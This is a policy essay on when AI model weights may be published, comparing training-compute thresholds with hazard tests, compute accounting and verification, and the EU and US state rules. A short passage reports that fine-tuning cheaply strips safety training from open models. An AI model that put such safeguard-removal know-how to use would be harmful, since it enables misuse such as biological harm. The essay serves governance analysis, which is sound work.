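# Measurable proxies for generality and tests for hazard as criteria for open release of AI models

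## Sorting AI models before their weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they hold what the model has learned. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source in the older sense. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who call a model open keep back the training data or some of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild it from scratch. But anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model in private, fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), build it into other software and pass the altered version on.

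Developers have published the weights of all sorts of models, from speech transcribers to chat models close to the best in the world. Some of these models could help a person do serious harm, so several proposals would allow narrow models to be released freely and restrict access to general or dangerous ones. Such a rule needs a criterion that an authority can apply to a model it has never seen before. One option is to use the model's generality, or a number that tends to rise with it, such as the amount of computation used in training. This is easy to apply, but it lets small dangerous models through. The other option is to test whether the model can help with a particular harm, such as making a biological weapon. This addresses the main concern more directly, but experts disagree about how to do it.

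### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access can watch for abuse, close accounts, fix a fault for every user at once, or retire the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews these controls and concludes that the developer loses all of them over every downloaded copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats the resulting asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem, since a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards.

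Licences do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models. Meta's licence terms forbade military use of its models, but according to reports that Özcan and colleagues cite, people in China used them for military purposes anyway. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help much either, because further training can undo it. Toh and Jain describe one team that removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta chat model, for less than $200 of computing, and another that showed about a hundred training examples can be enough to do this. The largest open models now require substantial hardware to fine-tune, and Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But a single professional team can strip the safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download.

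Filtering hazardous material out of the training data seems to be the most durable protection so far, since nobody can reactivate what the model never learned. But Tse and colleagues note that a user can still give the model the missing information while it is running.

The model a malicious user runs may be very different from the one the developer tested before release. Anyone who wants to stop a release has to decide before it happens, using whatever evidence exists by then.

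### The argument over openness

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the leading American systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), this prompted an open letter urging Washington not to restrict such models, signed by Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes a mostly economic case. Startups and universities can build on a strong model without paying to train one, customers can keep control of their data and change supplier, and competition lowers costs. The signatories also argue that open weights help security, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable strength that they can inspect and run themselves.

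Other arguments for openness rely less on markets. Tse and colleagues note that some research into what goes on inside a model requires direct access to its weights. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, argues that these models allow activists to fight authoritarian governments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists the spreading of power among the benefits, but warns that some models might enable acute misuse if developers released them openly, even with safeguards.

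Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign the letter. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and rejects a ban on all open models. He doubts the security argument, though. He worries that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while the defence takes years even if all goes well. He would require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

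Both sides have money at stake. Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business, and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models. The two sides are not far apart on what should trigger a restriction. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but once a published model has caused harm, it is too late to do anything about the copies that caused it. If harm has to be demonstrated before a model is restricted, the demonstration has to come from a test, which is roughly what Amodei is asking for.

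Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. An authority that tests the leading closed models therefore has some warning of what open models will be able to do fairly soon, though it cannot guess which open models will be able to do it.

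### Proposals that sort

The compromise of releasing narrow models and withholding the rest is based on how badly each could be misused. A speech-to-text model does little else however people alter it, so its worst misuse is modest and releasing it brings the benefits of openness with little risk. With a general model, nobody, including the developer, can list in advance what users will do. Some narrow models are also dangerous, because the one task they perform is harmful.

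Toh and Jain sort models into three tiers. Small teaching models have open weights. Models for research and development require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises, though some of these may still be open. The most capable models stay on servers, and only vetted organisations can use them. An assessor considers a model's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of misuse in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record, then assigns the highest tier that any one of these indicates. The scheme uses both generality and hazard as criteria, so a specialised tool for biological design can move up a tier because of its field alone.

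Tse and colleagues, of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sort models by risk. In their green zone a developer publishes the weights, in the yellow zone it releases the model in stages or to approved users, and in the red zone it suspends release. Because they consider what a well-resourced outsider could get the model to do through further training, an open model reaches a given danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 in stages like these. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

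*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes a separate scheme for biological tools. It has four risk levels, and only tools at the lowest level would be published in full. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established best practice for deciding which level a tool belongs to. The other schemes also lack an established way to assign models to their tiers or colours.

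### Two kinds of criterion

A generality proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for how many kinds of task a model can do. The best known is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). European law already uses it. Other proxies include parameter count and the breadth score, a single number that combines a model's results across several cognitive domains. Using compute this way assumes that more compute makes a more capable model and that a more capable model can do more harm. Both assumptions hold often enough for the measure to be useful. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a defence of the measure, recommends it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and advises against using it alone to decide what happens to them.

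A hazard criterion restricts models that can materially help someone cause severe harm in a named domain. To apply one, an authority needs a domain-hazard test, which is an evaluation meant to show whether a model can give that help.

Proxies for generality and tests for hazard can disagree in either direction. A program that plays Go better than any human is narrow and extremely capable, while a small chat model is general and mediocre at nearly everything, and neither is much of a danger to the public. A narrow program that was as capable with pathogen genomes would be more worrying than the chat model.

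Traffic law uses both a measurable proxy, the speed limit, and a test for hazard, the ban on reckless driving. Both rules aim to prevent the same deaths, but a camera can enforce the speed limit, whereas proving recklessness takes witnesses and a court. The speed limit also misses people who drive recklessly at low speed. A rule's administrability is how cheaply, early, predictably and verifiably an authority can apply it, and five questions cover most of it.

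1. What does the authority measure? The operations in a training run are a number. "Material help towards a biological weapon" is a judgement, and somebody has to turn it into a test before anyone can measure it.
2. Who can check the answer? Outsiders can verify a compute figure. A proper assessment of a biological tool takes people who know how weapons development works and where it gets stuck, and Carter and Butchello observe that many developers have neither the expertise nor the resources.
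3. When does the answer arrive? A developer can estimate compute before training starts. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a hazard result comes after the developer has spent the money.
4. What does it cost? Toh and Jain rank compute, benchmark scores and dangerous-capability tests, in that order, by how faithfully they reflect capability, and the cost rises in the same order.
5. How does it err? This includes errors that a developer brings about on purpose.

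A criterion can err by restricting a harmless model (a false alarm) or by letting a hazardous one through (a miss). Misses are more serious because nobody can undo a release. An authority that discovers a false alarm can lift the restriction, and the developer publishes late, but it can do nothing about copies of a hazardous model already in circulation.

Caution about publishing weights is justified up to a point, but a false alarm gets corrected only if someone re-examines the model, and a developer who expects one may never train the model at all. Harmless models are also presumably far more common than hazardous ones. Suppose one model in a hundred is hazardous, and a criterion catches all of these but also restricts 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would restrict 10 hazardous ones and about 50 harmless ones, or five false alarms for each catch, even though it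 sorts about 95 per cent of models correctly.

How much harm a missed hazard does depends on what people can already get. Tse and colleagues call the relevant quantity marginal risk, which is small for a model that only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere. They also warn that small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up over successive releases.

### Four invented models

Counting misses and false alarms requires knowing which models are hazardous, and for real models that is usually disputed. The four models below are therefore invented, and the last column stipulates whether each one is hazardous.

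| Invented model | What it does | Parameters | Training compute | Serious help towards biological harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | General chat model | 400 billion | 4×10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Model 2 | Chat model distilled from Model 1 | 30 billion | 3×10^24 FLOP | Yes |
| Model 3 | Speech transcriber | 2 billion | 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Model 4 | Genome design tool | 10 billion | 10^24 FLOP | Yes |

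"Serious help" here means help well beyond what a person could get from textbooks, search engines and models already public, once someone has removed any safeguards the developer added. The developer of Model 2 used distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, to keep the dangerous part of Model 1's ability with 7.5 per cent of Model 1's training compute. Model 4 is a biological design tool, a model trained on biological data to predict or design biological objects, in this case genomes. It cannot hold a conversation, and its training used exactly as much compute as that of the harmless Model 3.

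The correct decision is to hold back Models 1, 2 and 4 and let the developer of Model 3 publish. Four models are too few to score a criterion by, since a badly chosen threshold could sort them all correctly by luck. The reason a criterion gets a model right therefore matters as much as the result. Which criterion sorts all four correctly at a cost an authority can bear, and which could a developer evade while keeping the capability it was meant to restrict?

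## Counting and checking training compute

The four invented models came with training compute figures, but an authority dealing with a real model has to get the figure from the developer or estimate it. Each of the two common methods is a single multiplication, but people disagree about what should go into it.

### Two formulas

The parameter-based method starts from the design of the model. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model first makes a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. A second calculation then works out how to adjust every parameter, which costs about four more. That gives:

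FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, contain several worked examples. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, so the formula should include only the parameters in use. The formula also leaves out some operations that grow in number as the training texts get longer, though this usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds*, which Alexander Erben and three co-authors wrote in 2025 for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, compares the short formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula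 gave 3.8×10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gave 4.06×10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent.

The hardware-based method ignores the design of the model and starts from the chips that trained it:

FLOP = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The Commission's example is a language model with 1 billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. (It makes no difference whether 1,000 chips ran for 370 hours or 100 chips for 3,700.) An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation:

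370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission's figure is 6.5×10^23. Assuming 20 per cent utilisation would give 2.6×10^23, and assuming 60 per cent would give 7.9×10^23. The result also depends on using the peak speed for the number format used in training. Chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who trained with 8-bit numbers but used the 16-bit speed would report about half the true figure.

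Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. It covers whatever the developer did on the chips, however unusual, and it reveals less about the model than the parameter method, which requires the architecture and dataset size, both of which developers guard closely. But the hardware method cannot separate two jobs running on the same chip, and it omits work done on someone else's machines.

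### Using one count to check the other

An authority that has both counts can compare them. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models with enough published information for both and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An earlier study they cite gives a factor of 2 as the usual maximum. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of 10 as evidence that the developer had broken the rules.

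The Commission used only the hardware method for its 1-billion-parameter model, but the parameter formula can be used to estimate how many tokens the model trained on. Dividing its training compute of 6.5×10^23 by 6 × 10^9 gives about 10^14 tokens, or 100 trillion. The Commission's other language models trained on between 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. An inspector would want to know where the developer got nearly three times as much text as the largest of these, and why it was used to train so small a model.

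The discrepancy could have innocent explanations. If the model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the chips would have averaged about 16 per cent utilisation, which is low but possible. The reported hours might also include other work, such as running a larger model to produce training examples. But if the developer had declared 10 trillion tokens, the parameter-based count would be 6×10^22, eleven times lower than the hardware-based count, and the two would fall on opposite sides of the 10^23 threshold in the Commission's guidelines.

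The comparison is good at catching mistakes and careless lies, but much less effective against a developer who lies consistently, because the developer supplies the figures for both counts. A developer who cuts the declared chip-hours and the declared tokens by the same factor will produce two counts that agree. Erben and colleagues concede this and say that direct verification would require access to the hardware.

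They would still make every developer report both counts, and would compare the average with the threshold. It is unclear which average they mean, because their main text uses the geometric mean and their annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the counts differ. If a developer reported 0.8×10^25 and 1.3×10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.02×10^25 and the harmonic mean 0.99×10^25, so the model would cross a 10^25 threshold only under the geometric mean.

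The Commission did not adopt dual reporting. Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent, and they must document their assumptions. A developer could therefore honestly report 8×10^24 even if the true figure were slightly over 10^25. Errors of this size matter little for most models, because the thresholds are at least a factor of ten apart, but they give some leeway to a developer who plans to stay just below a threshold.

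### What belongs in the total

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to one of the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, this covers activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text, and everything after it is post-training.

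Post-training used to take too little compute to matter. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common form of it added about 1 per cent to the compute of Llama 3 405B. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, the figure was about 20 per cent. They say they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

Their own rule counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on that model's state at the time. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, shows why the second condition is needed. Choosing each move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while training on the result took about 10^11, so a count limited to parameter updates would leave out more than 99 per cent of the computation.

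They would also let a developer leave small steps out of its detailed accounts if together they make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the authority asks about them. This saves paperwork and makes sense for measuring size, but it is less reassuring for judging hazard. A late step in training the open model Tülu 405B taught it to favour better answers using about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train its base model. Erben and colleagues point out that steps this small can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that matter for systemic risk.

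The Commission and the JRC authors disagree about several techniques, and the differences can be large.

- **Synthetic data** is training material that another model generated. The Commission counts the compute spent generating it if the data are not public, including the samples the developer threw away. Erben and colleagues would leave it out if other developers could reuse the data, though they acknowledge that the recital points the other way. Suppose a developer spends 6×10^24 FLOP on training and 5×10^24 generating private data. The Commission's total is 1.1×10^25, which is over the threshold, and the JRC total is 6×10^24. On the guidelines' wording, the developer could also get the lower total from the Commission by publishing the data.
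- For **distillation**, both the Commission and the JRC authors leave out the compute that trained the stronger model. Model 2 therefore counts as 3×10^24 FLOP, with nothing added for the 4×10^25 that went into Model 1, which is one reason distillation can serve as a way round a threshold.
- **Merging** combines the weights of several models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's wording appears to add them up, giving 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving 10^25. They recognise that developers could hide compute this way, but they had seen no sign of it.

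No standard method exists for counting training compute, and it is hard to see how one could last. Developers keep inventing training techniques, and most publish little about how they divide their compute between them. Outsiders cannot determine some of the compute used. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for post-training, was produced with 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute nobody has disclosed. Outsiders also may not know whether a synthetic example was the only one a model wrote or the best of a hundred. Whatever definition a regulator picks, developers have a reason to move work into the part it leaves out.

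### Checking a declared run

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' self-reported figures and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

The easiest improvement would be to add a third estimate based on electricity use. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's energy consumption, and the Commission can demand the documents. An inspector could convert the energy into chip-hours and compare the result with the declared figure. Electricity figures are harder to fake than a token count if they come from the company's wider environmental reporting, though the developer still supplies them.

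Cloud companies are a better source, because they have no stake in the developer's answer unless the two belong to the same corporate group. They already record, for billing, which chips each customer rents, for how long and with what network connections. Erben and colleagues note that using tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks is good evidence of a large training run. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours rented and the speed of each chip gives an upper limit on the run's size, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other things.

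Ansari rates these records as usable now. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the users were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Each company's records also cover only its own business. A developer can split a run between several providers, or train in its own data centre, where there is no outside provider to ask.

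### Finding a run nobody declared

An inspector looking for an undeclared run has no reported compute figure to check, so they must first find out who could have trained a large model. Cloud providers could verify the identity of anyone renting more than a certain amount of compute, much as banks verify their customers to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, called for such checks on foreign customers of American providers. A customer can still spread its rentals across providers or countries, so the checks work well only if providers share information.

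Another approach is to keep a register of large clusters, using public announcements, chip sales and compulsory reports. The same executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. At 50 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over two days. A cluster of 2,000 H100s would take about 116 days, which is within the two to four months that big training runs commonly last. A register with that cutoff would therefore miss the smaller cluster, even though it could train a model above the EU's threshold.

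Satellite images and electricity data might reveal unreported clusters. Erben and colleagues would limit such monitoring to companies already under suspicion because it is intrusive. According to Ansari, power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and no published study gives a false alarm rate.

The regulator can also check declared compute by testing the finished model. More compute generally improves a model's average performance across many tasks, so a model that performs far better than its declared compute would suggest should be examined further. This would work for open-weight models without the developer's help, since anyone can download and test them. But honest developers also exceed the expected performance by using better methods. In one study that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went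 from 45 to 68 per cent on a mathematics test after extra training that used about 2 per cent of its original compute. Strong results on a single benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a developer has concealed compute, and even strong results across many tasks only justify asking more questions.

Employees know what their company trained, and if a developer owns its chips and lies consistently, a whistleblower may be the only realistic way to find out what it trained. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels for staff at both developers and cloud companies. Illinois's new statute includes confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

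Chips that count their own operations would be more dependable. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would be another 4 years before enough of them were in use.

Erben and colleagues say that the law may not allow much of this. They could not say whether the AI Act lets the authorities demand records from cloud companies or require them to check their customers' identities. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get other governments to cooperate. Cloud companies may also refuse to hand over confidential information about clients. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud provider for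 records to prove that they complied. This would help an honest developer, and the authority might learn something from a refusal. They expect comprehensive verification to remain infeasible without new laws or international agreements.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to request that it recall a model from the market. A recall comes too late once a model has been openly released, so the authority would have to check the compute before publication, and most of these methods take time.

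### The thresholds now in law

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, another law firm's summary. That threshold is ten times the EU's main one. IAPP's *The new frontier*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes how New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's. Most provisions of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares these rules with the EU's and the revoked American order, as they stood in December 2026.

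| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Invented models it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model (Commission guidelines) | More than 10^23, and able to generate language, or images or video from text | In application since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Models 1 and 2 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 | Same | Model 1 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Enacted September 2025 | None |
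| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Enacted December 2025, amended March 2026 | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Enacted July 2026, mostly effective January 2027 | None |
| US Executive Order 14110, general threshold | More than 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | None |
| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 | Revoked January 2025 | Model 4 |

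None of these rules forbids publishing weights. They impose duties such as documentation, safety testing and incident reports, though an authority could use the same numbers to decide which models need permission for release. In the EU, openness can even reduce a developer's duties, because the Commission exempts general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation requirements if they meet certain conditions and do not pose systemic risk. The developer of Model 2, which is hazardous but below 10^25, might therefore have less paperwork if it published the weights.

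Model 3, the speech transcriber, crosses 10^23 FLOP and produces text, so it meets the EU's criterion for a general-purpose model. But the Commission's guidelines give a nearly identical case, a transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, as an example of a model that is out of scope because it can do only one thing. The criterion therefore produces a false positive that a person has to correct. Model 4 used the same compute but falls outside the EU criterion because it designs genomes and does not generate language. The only rule in the table that would have covered it is no longer in force, and that rule depended on the type of training data as well as compute.

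California's legislators knew that their compute threshold would leave some models out. In the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says that legislators had narrowed the bill to answer opponents, partly by excluding models below the threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation.

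The state rules may not last in their current form. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment, though these are still proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft bill in the US Senate would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

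### Should Europe's threshold go up?

Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the authority will not have enough staff to examine them all properly. By an estimate they cite, 10^25 FLOP costs only about $7 million, and the price falls every year. They would set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review it twice a year, because the compute used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold annually.

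This advice is sensible for an office that wants to know what the leading companies are about to produce, but much less suitable for deciding which weights a developer may publish. A model does not become safer because twenty others have overtaken it, although Erben and colleagues suggest that society can adapt to a given level of capability over time. If the EU raised its compute threshold for systemic risk to 10^26, Model 1 would fall below it, and the threshold would cover none of the three hazardous models.

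They answer that the AI Act also allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. The Commission could use this power for Models 1 and 2, but it would first have to find out what those models can do, which it cannot learn from a FLOP count. It could not designate Model 4, because the power covers only general-purpose models.

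## Capable models below a compute threshold

Legislators set a compute threshold at roughly the amount of compute used to train the most capable models of the day. Developers then learn to reach the same capability with less compute. The threshold stays the same, so the models just below it get better every year.

More models also exceed the threshold because the leading developers keep increasing their training compute. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted about 20 models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold at the end of 2024. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the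 Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. The threshold was still 10^25 in September, when *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the rules.

Better techniques are a reason to lower the threshold, but Erben and colleagues would raise it because so many models exceed it. EU law leans towards adjusting to the leading models. It presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models, whose level of capability is not fixed, according to the Commission's guidelines. A developer can rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark scores. If the developer of Model 1 notified the Commission in a year when the leading models were far ahead, it could argue that its model was no longer among them. The Commission might refuse, since Model 1 is four times over the threshold. If it agreed, the developer would no longer have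 to meet the systemic-risk duties for Model 1, even though the model would be just as useful for biological harm.

Some capable models fall below a compute threshold because of ordinary progress, and others because a developer wanted to avoid the duties that apply above it. The technique is often the same in both cases. Meta made the smaller Llama 4 models partly by distillation from a larger one called Behemoth, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains in a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff that developers do this because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Another developer could use distillation to stay under a threshold. The motive doesn't change what the published weights can do, but it affects the remedy. An authority can respond to ordinary progress only by moving the threshold, but it can sometimes prevent avoidance by changing what counts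 toward the threshold.

### Better algorithms and data

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI company Cohere, lists ways to improve a model without more compute, including removing duplicates from the training text, discarding low-quality text and designing better networks. One of its examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. The comparison probably overstates the compute saved, because compute also depends on the amount of training text, and a small model can train on far more text than a large one.

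A compute count cannot include operations that a better method made unnecessary. The Commission's guidelines also exclude the experiments that led to that method if their only contribution was what the staff learned. The remaining option is to lower the threshold, but someone would have to work out by how much. The obvious way is to retrain a model repeatedly with one improvement removed each time. Erben and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive for researchers and ask whether the enforcement authorities could pay for it.

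### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns either from text that a stronger model (the teacher) wrote or from the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next word. The student can learn more per example from either than from ordinary text, so it needs less compute to reach a given level of capability.

Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary widely, partly because they compare different things. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos assume a saving of up to ten times, but they also show results in which the best distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60 per cent less compute. That last comparison is the most useful here because it shows how much compute an equally good model would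 need if trained from scratch. At that rate, Model 2, which took 3×10^24 FLOP, would have needed about 7.5×10^24, still under the EU's threshold. At a tenfold saving, it would have needed 3×10^25, which is over the threshold.

The Commission's count of a distilled model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos propose either covering a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold by the amount of compute that distillation saves, to 10^24 operations in the EU and 10^25 in the US.

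Both repairs depend on knowing that distillation took place, and the first also requires knowing the teacher's training compute. A developer could train a large teacher and release only the student, and Ansari notes that authorities cannot independently check for distillation. The teacher may also belong to another company. A team of six trained Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, on the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Such a team cannot report how much compute OpenAI used to train those models unless OpenAI discloses it.

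### Building on an existing model

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and continuing the training. The enlarged model learns faster than a new one because part of it already works. Pistillo and Villalobos cite savings of 20 to 76 per cent. Kickstarting is a related method from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A new program first learns from older ones but may go on to surpass them. In one experiment, a kickstarted program needed about a tenth as many steps to match one trained from scratch, and it finished 42 per cent better.

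Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who builds on existing weights must count the compute that trained them. A developer who trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and enlarges it with another 4×10^24 therefore reports 1.2×10^25, which is over the EU's 10^25 threshold. The count does not capture compute saved by enlarging a model instead of training from scratch. If the developer had used 4×10^24 and then 2×10^24, the reported total would be 6×10^24, even if training an equally good model from scratch would have taken twice as much. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for enlarged models to 5×10^24, or to 2×10^24 to allow for the largest savings.

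### Post-training for reasoning

Reasoning training is a form of post-training in which a model attempts difficult problems and learns from its successful attempts. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably the same model after reasoning training and with more time to think. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems of a mathematics test. The reasoning training probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not published the figures and Epoch AI describes its estimates as best guesses.

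The evidence from DeepSeek is firmer. Reasoning training raised its R1-Zero model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent and took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Erben and colleagues give a similar figure, 20 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1.

The EU counts the compute used to train a model to reason, but it gives every operation the same weight. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and adds a fifth of that for reasoning. The total of 9.6×10^24 is still under the 10^25 threshold, but the model may now be several times better at mathematics. The count also omits the compute used to train reward models, which grade the model's attempts, although OpenAI researchers partly credited them for the company's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

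In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. That pace could not last long. If reasoning training starts at 10 per cent of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase makes the two equal, and after that it can grow only as fast as the developer's whole budget. The split in late 2026 is uncertain because few developers publish it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on outside inspection of AI companies, uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong, and adds that reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have both become relatively more important.

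One possible fix is a separate limit for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, one of which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP in total or 10^23 in post-training. If the developers of Models 1 and 2 had spent a fifth of their compute on post-training, as DeepSeek did, they would have used 80 and 6 times the post-training limit, respectively. But the late step in training Tülu 405B used 5×10^20 FLOP, far below that limit. The proposal would also require licensing or monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, which would cover all four invented models, including the harmless speech transcriber.

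### Extra compute at the time of use

A user can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request than usual improves answers as much as using about 100 times more training compute. The gains then level off for most tasks, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more compute per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. *Beyond Training* gives a similar illustration, in which a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training needs only 10^24.

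Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra compute used to answer requests into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the model's training total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer offered it at 10^14, the authority would treat it as a 10^26 model. Pistillo and Villalobos doubt many developers would do this to avoid regulation, because each request would be so expensive.

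That reassurance applies much less to open weights than to a company with millions of customers. Once the weights are public, each user decides how much compute to spend, and someone who wants one dangerous answer needs only enough compute for that answer. An H100 chip running at its peak speed performs 10^14 operations in about a tenth of a second. Even if every word of a thousand-word answer took that many operations, one chip could finish in a few minutes.

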